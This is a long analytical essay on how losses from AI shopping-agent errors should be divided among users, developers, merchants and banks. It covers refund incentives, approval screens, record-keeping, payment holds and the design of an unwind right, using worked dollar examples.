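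The survey shows that people are careless, but not that refunds made them so, because it didn't compare them with people who had to bear their own losses. In Britain, reported scams did not rise after banks had to refund most victims, which is weak evidence against refunds making people much more careless.

Users who expect a refund still have some reason to be careful. Ronald Mann, a law professor whom Facciolo quotes, lists the hassle of reversing a charge and doubts about whether the bank will pay. But hassle alone probably wouldn't persuade a user to make the 40-cent check. After the developer's testing, only one check in 200 prevents a bad purchase, so avoiding the trouble of getting a refund would have to be worth more than $80 to the user.

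Making users bear the loss doesn't guarantee that they will look for mistakes. Facciolo describes a blogger who discovered that a pornography site had taken $75 a month from his late mother's bank account for five years. Neither of his parents had noticed the payments, which totaled about $4,500.

#### False claims

A refund also tempts people to claim for purchases they merely regret. Suppose the developer bears all the losses, 1% of purchases really go wrong, and users make false claims on another 0.5%. The developer then pays out $1.50 per purchase instead of $1.00. The extra 50 cents is a transfer from honest users, who pay higher prices, to dishonest ones. That would be unfair, but the money isn't wasted the way a non-refundable flight for the wrong weekend is.

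The cost of investigating claims, however, is a real waste. If users know the risk and check their orders, making the developer pay saves only 10 cents per purchase compared with leaving the loss with users. With claims on 1% of purchases, a handling cost of $10 per claim would cancel that saving, or about $6.70 with the false claims included. If users underestimated the risk and did not check, the break-even cost would be $70 per claim without any false claims.

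Shavell cites estimates that running America's liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, handling a $100 claim would cost more than the rule could save, even in the $70 case. For small purchases, developer liability therefore makes economic sense only if most refunds are nearly automatic.

#### Delegating too much

The number of errors also depends on how many purchases people delegate. Shavell distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity, such as how many miles someone drives. Even a careful driver has an occasional accident, so a pointless trip adds to the expected harm.

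When both sides take care, each delegated purchase costs $1.20 in precautions and losses. If buying by hand carries no such risk, a user should delegate only when the agent saves more than $1.20 worth of effort. If the developer bore every loss and charged per order, it would charge $1.30, which would discourage users from delegating trivial purchases.

Under a flat monthly subscription, users pay nothing for an additional order. A user might delegate a purchase that saves them effort worth 10 cents but costs the developer $1.30, which the developer would recover by raising everyone's subscription. Charging users a small fee per order, or a share of each loss, would discourage them from delegating such purchases.

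Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can always give both sides the right incentives about how much to engage in an activity. Each side would have to face the whole loss, but any compensation one side pays the other reduces the recipient's loss. Both could face the whole loss from a $100 mistake if the developer paid a $100 fine to the state and the user received no compensation.

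In the example, both would then take care without anyone having to check. But users would have little reason to report a mistake, and the developer could offer them a few dollars to keep quiet.

### Approval screens that nobody reads

The 40-cent check works only if the user reads the order. Someone who has approved 99 correct orders may click through the next one without looking. Citibank's staff did much the same with the warning about Revlon's loan, although they were professionals sending millions of dollars.

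An approval screen can even reduce care. If the law treats a click as the user's acceptance of the order, the developer can shift its losses to users by displaying a screen that costs almost nothing, and then has no reason to test the agent. If users don't read the screen, the total returns to $2.00, plus the time they spend clicking.

Asking users to check fewer orders could work better. Suppose the developer's testing identifies the riskiest 10% of orders, such as unusually large or non-refundable ones, and these contain 80% of the remaining errors. If users check only those orders and catch half of the errors in them, checking costs an average of four cents per purchase and prevents 40 cents of losses. Adding 30 cents for testing and 60 cents of remaining losses brings the total to 94 cents, compared with $1.20 for checking every order.

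Users would also have more reason to read these screens, because 8% of the flagged orders would be wrong. A user who bore only the first $20 of a loss would save 80 cents on average by spending 40 cents on a careful check. If the developer bore the other $80, it would have a reason to choose carefully which orders to flag, but it would not if a click moved the whole loss to the user.

### Merchants and banks

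Merchants can also prevent some errors, for example by asking an agent to confirm an unusual quantity. But an American merchant that can keep the money for 26 ink cartridges profits from the mistake and has little reason to ask. Under the European right to withdraw, the merchant would lose $150 on the returned cartridges, so a check costing a few cents might be worthwhile.

Douglass found similar problems in the card rules of 2009. Because issuers bore most fraud losses in shops, many shop assistants didn't glance at the card. Online, issuers had little reason to promote identity checks at checkout, because each successful check moved the fraud risk from the merchant to them. American merchants later adopted chip terminals, which suggests that they do respond when the loss depends on a precaution the network can see.

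An issuer could prevent some errors by refusing payments from unreliable agents. Suppose it earns $1.50 on a $100 purchase and has to pay for agent errors. If users don't check their orders, an untested agent would cost it $2.00 per purchase in errors and a tested one $1.00. The issuer would accept only agents whose developers could prove they had tested them. But it might also decline many correct orders because they looked unusual.

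Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, argues that card networks have too many participants to negotiate the cheapest arrangement that banks, merchants and developers could in theory reach, so the most powerful party sets the rules. The loss often goes to the party least likely to leave when its costs rise, even if it can do little to prevent fraud. Levitin recommends that regulators coordinate card security through a body that represents everyone involved.

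The same problem could affect the rules for AI agents. AI developers, payment companies and shopping platforms are now writing the technical standards, and Wagman observes that each would prefer someone else to bear the loss. Merchants that depend on card sales might have to accept responsibility for errors only the developer could have prevented.

### Cash machines in America and Britain

A comparison of American and British cash machines offers some evidence of what happens when the company running a system can refuse to pay. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson studied disputed withdrawals in the early 1990s. He reports that after an American court believed a customer over her bank's experts, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud. British banks usually denied that their systems could be wrong. They told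 customers they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had taken the money.

The American rule, which required banks to prove fraud, attracted some false claims. These cost the average bank about $15,000 a year, which Anderson considers minor, though it would come to $150 million a year across 10,000 banks. He also credits the rule with encouraging banks to develop better security, including encryption and video cameras. Cameras helped banks expose false claims as well as catch thieves, so the rule gave banks another reason to install them.

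British banks made it harder to discover their own failures by refusing refunds. Branch staff turned customers away, and banks kept no central record of complaints that might have revealed a pattern. Employees who stole cards and PINs often used cash machines near the victim's home. The banks took this as evidence that the customer had been careless, because they expected a computer fault to cause errors all over the country. Anderson argues that staff were more likely to steal because they knew the bank would probably blame the customer.

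Large companies did better because they employed people to check their bank accounts. When they found an unexplained payment, they demanded the paperwork and got a refund if the bank couldn't produce it. A business that logs its agent's orders might similarly do better in a dispute than a consumer with only a chat window.

No one knows how many British cash machine withdrawals went wrong. In 1992 a minister said that at most two of the three million daily withdrawals did. During the litigation that followed, the estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000. Anderson guessed one in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of an error.

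Anderson was not a neutral observer, since he advised the customers suing the banks. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) describes the case as 2,000 people seeking £2 million from 13 banks. The original study also gives no comparable fraud rates for the two countries, so it can't show that Americans suffered less fraud or, if they did, that the refund rule was the reason.

Some of the evidence points the other way. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 processing centres had bought the secure devices meant to protect customers' PINs. Most of the banks had not taken this precaution, even though they had to pay for fraud.

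The British banks' handling of cash-machine complaints shows how a company can fail to learn from losses it doesn't bear. A shopping agent's developer could make the same mistake if it blamed every complaint on a badly worded request and never counted the agent's errors. But a shopper can write a clearer request or read an order before approving it, whereas a bank customer could do nothing to stop an employee from stealing a new card and PIN. The cash-machine evidence is therefore a stronger argument for making developers bear some of the loss than for relieving users of all of it.

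## Designing an unwind right for agent purchases

An unwind right has to settle whether the parties undo the purchase, who pays at first, and who pays in the end. A lawmaker could decide each of these separately. In the cartridge example, the merchant could take back the 25 spare ink cartridges, the issuer could credit the user at once, and the developer could later cover the $180 cost of the return.

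A chargeback settles who refunds the buyer and who bears the loss in a single step. When an issuer files a claim as "goods not as described", it reverses the payment and puts the cost on the merchant. Britain's scam refunds handle the two separately. The victim's bank refunds the victim within days, then collects half from the bank that received the money.

*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) divides the problem into six questions: whether the agent had permission to act, what it did, whether that met the request, who caused any failure, what loss followed, and what payment should result. For the cartridge order, the recorded mandate allowed the purchase, but the agent bought 26, which did not match the request. The developer's software caused the failure, which will cost $180 to put right. These first five answers are mostly matters of fact, but deciding who should pay the $180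 involves a choice.

### The parts of the right

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for an unwind right for agent purchases. Industry proposals focus on defining what an agent may do. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments*, for example, announces a white paper in which Meta and an industry coalition propose using recorded mandates and payment tokens to mark the limits of an agent's authority. The design below therefore combines published proposals with rules inferred from the laws and markets described earlier. Its figures are illustrative.

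| Part | Rule | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Test of error | None before dispatch. Afterwards, the order must depart from the mandate or the request, or be abnormal | Inferred combination of existing tests |
| Notice | Any time before dispatch, then 14 days from delivery | Inferred from the European right to withdraw |
| Goods used or resold | The user pays for what they used and gives credit for what they sold | Inferred |
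| Merchant's costs | The party at fault pays for handling and lost value | Inferred from CME's rule for futures |
| Charge to deter abuse | A $20 deposit, which the user gets back if the claim succeeds | Inferred |
| Arbiter | A neutral decision that stays provisional until the time for appeal ends | Published by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan |
| Missing records | They count against whoever controlled the logging | Published by Yao |

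A breach of the recorded mandate is the easiest error to prove, because software can compare the mandate with the order. But that comparison would not catch the error in the cartridge order, because the mandate had no quantity. The right should therefore also cover purchases made under a mandate that leaves out part of the user's request. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the company that wrote it, and a similar rule for mandates would give developers a reason to record requests fully.

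A test of abnormal quantity does not require a record of what the user asked for. It might flag any order of more than five times what the household buys in a year. For a household that buys two cartridges a year, 26 would count as abnormal and eight would not. The test would miss the flights booked for the wrong weekend, and it would also flag a family stocking up for a new home business. An abnormal order should therefore count as an error unless somebody shows that the user wanted it.

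Letting users cancel without giving a reason avoids arguments about what they wanted, but somebody then has to pay for returns by people who changed their minds. The amount depends on timing. Cancelling the 25 cartridges before dispatch costs almost nothing, so the user could do it without giving a reason. Returning them after delivery costs $180, which justifies asking for evidence. Europeans would keep their existing 14-day right either way.

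Free cancellation is of little use to a user who doesn't know about the order, so the developer should send an itemised message as soon as the agent buys something. If the developer doesn't, the 14-day cancellation period should start only when the user finds out about the purchase.

A user who has put three of the spare cartridges in a printer should pay $120 for them and return the other 22. If the user has sold ten to a neighbour for $35 each, they have lost $50, because the ten cost $400. Taking those ten back would have cost the merchant $60 in handling and resale losses, so the sale was the better remedy and the party at fault should cover the $50. Small errors may not justify a return. When an agent with a £200 limit spends £202, as in the example from the Clifford Chance meeting, a £2 payment is enough.

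An honest merchant should recover the $150 it loses on the returned cartridges, but not its profit on them, because nobody wanted to buy them. FBT Gibbons argues that how well a merchant checked matters, as well as its reliance on the order. Merchants that required clear identification of the agent, or kept evidence of what they received, would have a better claim. A merchant that shipped after receiving a cancellation should bear the $150 loss itself.

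#### How large a deposit deters false claims

The programme for an April 2026 conference run by Nacha, which governs American bank-to-bank transfers, warned that agent shopping could increase returns, disputes and "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute charges they really made. A deposit discourages this only if false claims usually fail. Suppose a user who really wanted 26 cartridges regrets the purchase and says they asked for one. If the claim succeeds, they avoid the $180 return cost, and if it fails, they lose $20. With p as the chance of success, the expected gain from lying is:

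180p − 20(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above 10%. A $180 deposit would raise the break-even point to 50%, but it would also deter an honest user whose poor evidence gave them only a 40% chance of winning. Better records would work better than a larger deposit because they reduce p for liars and raise it for honest users.

#### Who decides

Even if the money is held until a dispute ends, someone must still decide the dispute. In the RAILS design, several independent checkers examine a claim. One might compare receipts, another might check the limits, an AI model might read the request, and a person might handle difficult cases. Each checker must state what evidence it used, and no significant payment may be based on evidence that falls below a standard the parties agreed on beforehand.

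That guarantee covers only the grade of the evidence, so the decision can still be wrong. A genuine receipt for 26 cartridges is excellent evidence of what the agent ordered, but it doesn't show what the user wanted. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who work for the company Evolutionairy AI, also warn against relying on an AI judge alone, since such judges tend to favour longer answers and people can manipulate them. But a $180 claim is too small to justify paying a panel of experts, so software would have to decide most claims, with a person hearing appeals.

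### What the records must show

In the case of the unwanted shirt, the retailer, developer and payment company can all have accurate records that don't link the charge to the instruction not to buy. The Fortune article lists five things that would together link them: a verified connection between the user's account, the agent and the task; limits specific to that task; a way to match records across companies; a check before each action; and protection against later changes.

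FBT Gibbons names five records that will decide most disputes. The last column below is an inference that extends Yao's rule on missing logs from developers to merchants and issuers.

| Record | In the cartridge case | Who should keep it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | "One ink cartridge, up to $40" | Developer | The user's plausible account stands |
| Permissions when the agent bought | A $40 unit price and no quantity | Developer | The order counts as a breach |
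| The agent's steps | How it arrived at 26 | Developer | The mistake counts as the software's |
| The merchant's terms at that moment | Pack size, price and returns policy | Merchant | The merchant loses its claim to compensation |
| Payment authorisation | The token, the amount and any agreed limit | Issuer | The issuer pays if the user shows there was a limit |

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tested how ready merchants' websites are for AI agents, points out that only the agent keeps a record of the terms displayed when it decides to buy. If the agent's log records "free returns" and the merchant's page now lists a "15% restocking fee", nobody can tell whether the agent misread the page or the merchant changed it. Merchants could prevent this by sending the agent a signed copy of the terms with each order.

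FBT Gibbons predicts that the party with the better record will control how others see the dispute. Without a rule on missing evidence, this would put a consumer who has only a chat window at a disadvantage. Yao's rule on missing evidence is fairer because the developer decides what to log. It should still allow for honest failures. If a developer's server breaks down, the merchant's and issuer's records may be enough to show what happened.

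Developers have a reason to edit a log that shows they were wrong. When the agent places an order, the developer could send the issuer a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full log. The code reveals nothing about the user's conversation, but it won't match the log if anybody alters it later. This would also meet Wagman's concern that others should be able to verify a mandate without needlessly seeing the user's private instructions. However, a fingerprint can't show that the original log was complete.

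The AI AGENT Act, a US bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require some of these records. According to a summary of the earlier draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), agents would have to keep real-time records and give them to the user, unless the user had asked for them to be deleted. Agents would also have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Buying 26 cartridges would seem to breach both duties.

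The bill does not create an unwind right. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that users could not waive the duties, but that the bill doesn't say how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide a loss. A provider certified by a recognised body would also be presumed to have complied. If certifiers were lax, a provider could use its certificate to resist a claim about a plainly wrong order. The Fortune article adds that the bill does not expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems.

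Yao would count a user's decision to switch off confirmations against them if the decision was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. A user who lets an agent buy office supplies up to $50 without asking has accepted some bad orders within that limit, but not one for $1,040.

### Holds for purchases that nobody can reverse

Some purchases cannot be returned. If an agent books a $320 deep clean when the user asked for a $120 standard one, a full refund would give the user a free clean, so they should get back at most the $200 difference. If it buys $200 of concert tickets for the wrong night and the user resells them for $140, cancelling the original sale would hurt the new owner. The party at fault should instead pay the user's $60 loss. For purchases like these, and for cryptocurrency transfers, delaying the payment can protect the user better than a right to reverse it.

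*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) gives a detailed design for delaying stablecoin payments, which sellers otherwise receive immediately and irreversibly. The agent accepts a signed offer that fixes the price, deadlines and refund rules, and a program on the blockchain holds the money. When the seller delivers, the company operating the system releases the payment. If the seller doesn't deliver, the operator can return the money, or the buyer can reclaim it once the hold expires. Later refunds can follow the seller's own rules, for example by returning the refundable part of a fare.

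The deadlines need care because the seller and the blockchain use separate clocks. An airline must not issue a ticket so late that the traveller can take back the money and still fly. Mohammadkhani and colleagues require a safety margin between the last moment for issuing the ticket and the moment the buyer can reclaim the payment:

margin = sending time + time to enter the blockchain + time to become final + clock error

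If these take two, three, one and one minutes, the margin is seven minutes in total. A traveller who can reclaim the money at 6 p.m. needs the airline to issue the ticket by 5.53 p.m.

The authors, who work for XDC AI, the intended operator, acknowledge that the operator could release the money even if the seller had delivered nothing, leaving the buyer to ask for a refund or challenge the payment. They also acknowledge that they have not yet measured the system in use. *TessPay* (2026) proposes a similar sequence, in which funds stay locked until there is proof that the agent has carried out the task.

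Neither arrangement would reliably stop an honest mistake, because both release the money on delivery, which doesn't show that the agent bought what the user wanted. If an agent books a flight for the wrong weekend, the airline still issues a valid ticket and gets paid. To catch agent error, the hold has to last until the user has had a chance to check the purchase.

Suppose an airline charges $5 to hold seats for two hours while the developer sends the user the dates and the fare. If 1% of bookings are wrong, each wrong booking costs $2,000, and half of users notice in time, the hold saves an average of $10 per booking and is worth buying. If only 0.4% are wrong, it saves $4, which is less than the fee. A sensible rule would therefore limit holds to expensive purchases that the user can't cancel later.

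For data that costs a tenth of a cent, a daily cap works better than a delay, since even 5,000 such payments total only $5. A 24-hour wait makes more sense for larger transfers to a new recipient. It would have given the owner of the Lobstar Wilde bot time to stop its gift to a stranger. PYMNTS reports a warning that software sent to buy one thing may have access to more of the user's money than it needs, which is another reason to give the agent a separate balance.

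### Five ways to place the loss

People who manage fraud disagree about who should pay, and there are reasonable arguments for each answer. Digital Transactions (2026) reports a survey in which 39% of fraud and risk leaders held the AI provider responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank. These are industry opinions, which may depend on where the respondents work.

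Supporters of making the user pay can point out that only the user knows what they wanted, and that the user chose the agent, wrote the request and gets the convenience. Under this rule, merchants and banks can rely on completed purchases, nobody has to investigate the user's conversation with the agent, and careful users don't subsidise careless ones. Current American law also takes roughly this approach to honest agent errors. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments* stresses that the white paper does not call for immediate new regulation.

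The case for charging the merchant is that it can resell the cartridges, spread the cost of returns over thousands of sales and question an order that looks odd. Participants at the Clifford Chance meeting expected merchants to decide which agents may shop with them, so a merchant could turn away an unreliable agent. European shops already bear much of the cost of returns, regardless of fault.

An issuer has the money and the dispute staff, and the user already knows how to reach it. Under this allocation, it would refund the user promptly and then try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. FBT Gibbons notes that American banks can't contract out of their duties to consumers, but they can make business partners promise to reimburse them. Without such promises, the loss could stay with a bank that never saw the request.

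The developer can correct the software, keeps the log and learns from every claim it pays. At the European Law Institute's webinar, speakers discussed suppliers as the parties best placed to avoid the risk. FBT Gibbons expects that some developers may voluntarily cover a limited amount of agent error to win users' trust. If a shopping service runs on another company's model, the service should pay first, because the user has a contract with it. It should then recover the money from the model maker if the model was at fault. Goodwin writes that the law currently does not settle disputes between users and agent providers, although following card network rules would not protect a provider from a customer's claim.

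A shared pool would pay users even if a developer went bankrupt, and would spread the losses from a sudden fault across the industry. Clifford Chance's participants suggested insurance or money set aside in advance for larger transactions, with lighter arrangements for small ones. Like an insurer, the pool would have to charge more for unreliable agents.

The table lists the outcomes inferred from each rule for the cartridge order, an agent that pays $1,000 to a fake shop, and the user who falsely claims to have asked for one cartridge.

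| Who pays in the end | The $180 return cost | The fake shop | The dishonest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | User loses $1,000 | Lying gains nothing |
| Merchant | Merchant | The shop has gone, so its bank or the user loses $1,000 | Merchant loses $180 and has no record of the request |
| Issuer with recourse | Developer if its contract says so, otherwise issuer | Issuer, unless it recovers from the shop's bank or the developer | Issuer loses $180 unless it can get the log |
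| Developer | Developer | Developer loses $1,000 | Developer can use its log to defeat the claim |
| Pool | Pool, through its members' contributions | Pool loses $1,000 | Pool loses $180 unless the arbiter checks the log |

For the cartridge order, the developer is the best party to bear the loss. It wrote the faulty mandate, and neither the issuer nor an ordinary merchant could have known about the missing quantity. But the user shouldn't have to pursue the developer for the money. The issuer could credit the user while the cartridges are being returned, collect the $1,000 from the merchant, and bill the developer for the $180.

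The fake shop is a harder case. A card user can already dispute goods that never arrived, so the problem mainly concerns bank transfers and stablecoins. If hidden text on the page took over the agent, better software might have stopped it. If the shop would have fooled a careful person, the bank that opened the shop's account may have had a better chance of catching it. Splitting the $1,000 equally between the developer and that bank, as Britain does between two payment firms, would give both a reason to look for fake shops. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that honest sellers will also write pages to attract AI agents, and that persuasion will be hard to distinguish from interference.

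The dishonest user should lose under any rule that uses the log. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes giving the merchant a signed proof of what the user approved, which it can use against someone who later denies authorising a purchase. That proof would expose the lie if it recorded "26 cartridges". But if it recorded only a unit price, as in the original example, it would be identical for the honest and the dishonest user, and only the original request would distinguish them.

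### Firms, small developers and open-source agents

Businesses can resolve much of this by contract in advance, and Clifford Chance's participants thought regulators need not intervene in detail. But businesses' records may be no better than a consumer's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical payment between a bank's payment agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent. Each agent can connect to the other's systems, but the limits on their authority are in paper documents and separate systems that neither can read. If the customer disputes the payment, neither company can show which agent acted under what authority.

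Two such firms should put their limits where the software can check them before each payment, and agree in advance who keeps the log. They also need a shorter notice period, because the goods may be hard to resell. RAILS gives the example of a procurement agent that wrongly decides a $40,000 part meets a specification. The supplier may have made that part to order. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a project with UNCITRAL, running until March 2027, to write standard terms for both business and consumer deals. A two-person office using an off-the-shelf agent has little more bargaining power than a household, so it should get the consumer version of the unwind right.

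A small developer may be unable to keep a generous promise. The European Law Institute's model rules for consumer assistants scale obligations to the size of the business, but reducing the developer's obligations doesn't reduce the user's loss. It would be better to limit how much the agent can lose. A developer with 500 users and $50,000 set aside could pay each user $100 if one fault hit them all at once. Until it joined a pool or bought more cover, the developer could let the agent buy alone only when a mistake would cost $100 or less, and have it ask for approval above that.

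With an open-source agent, there may be no company to charge. If someone downloads free software, changes its settings and runs it with their own card, they are both user and operator, and the volunteers who wrote the code have no income from it to pay claims. The user could still cancel before dispatch or use any right to return the goods, but would normally bear the $180 loss. A company that sells access to the same software should pay like any other developer, because it chose to offer the service and can include the cost in its price.

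Issuers might respond by refusing every agent that isn't backed by a large company. This would protect them but shut out careful small projects and leave the market to a few big firms. A less restrictive option would be a low-limit card that only the agent uses.
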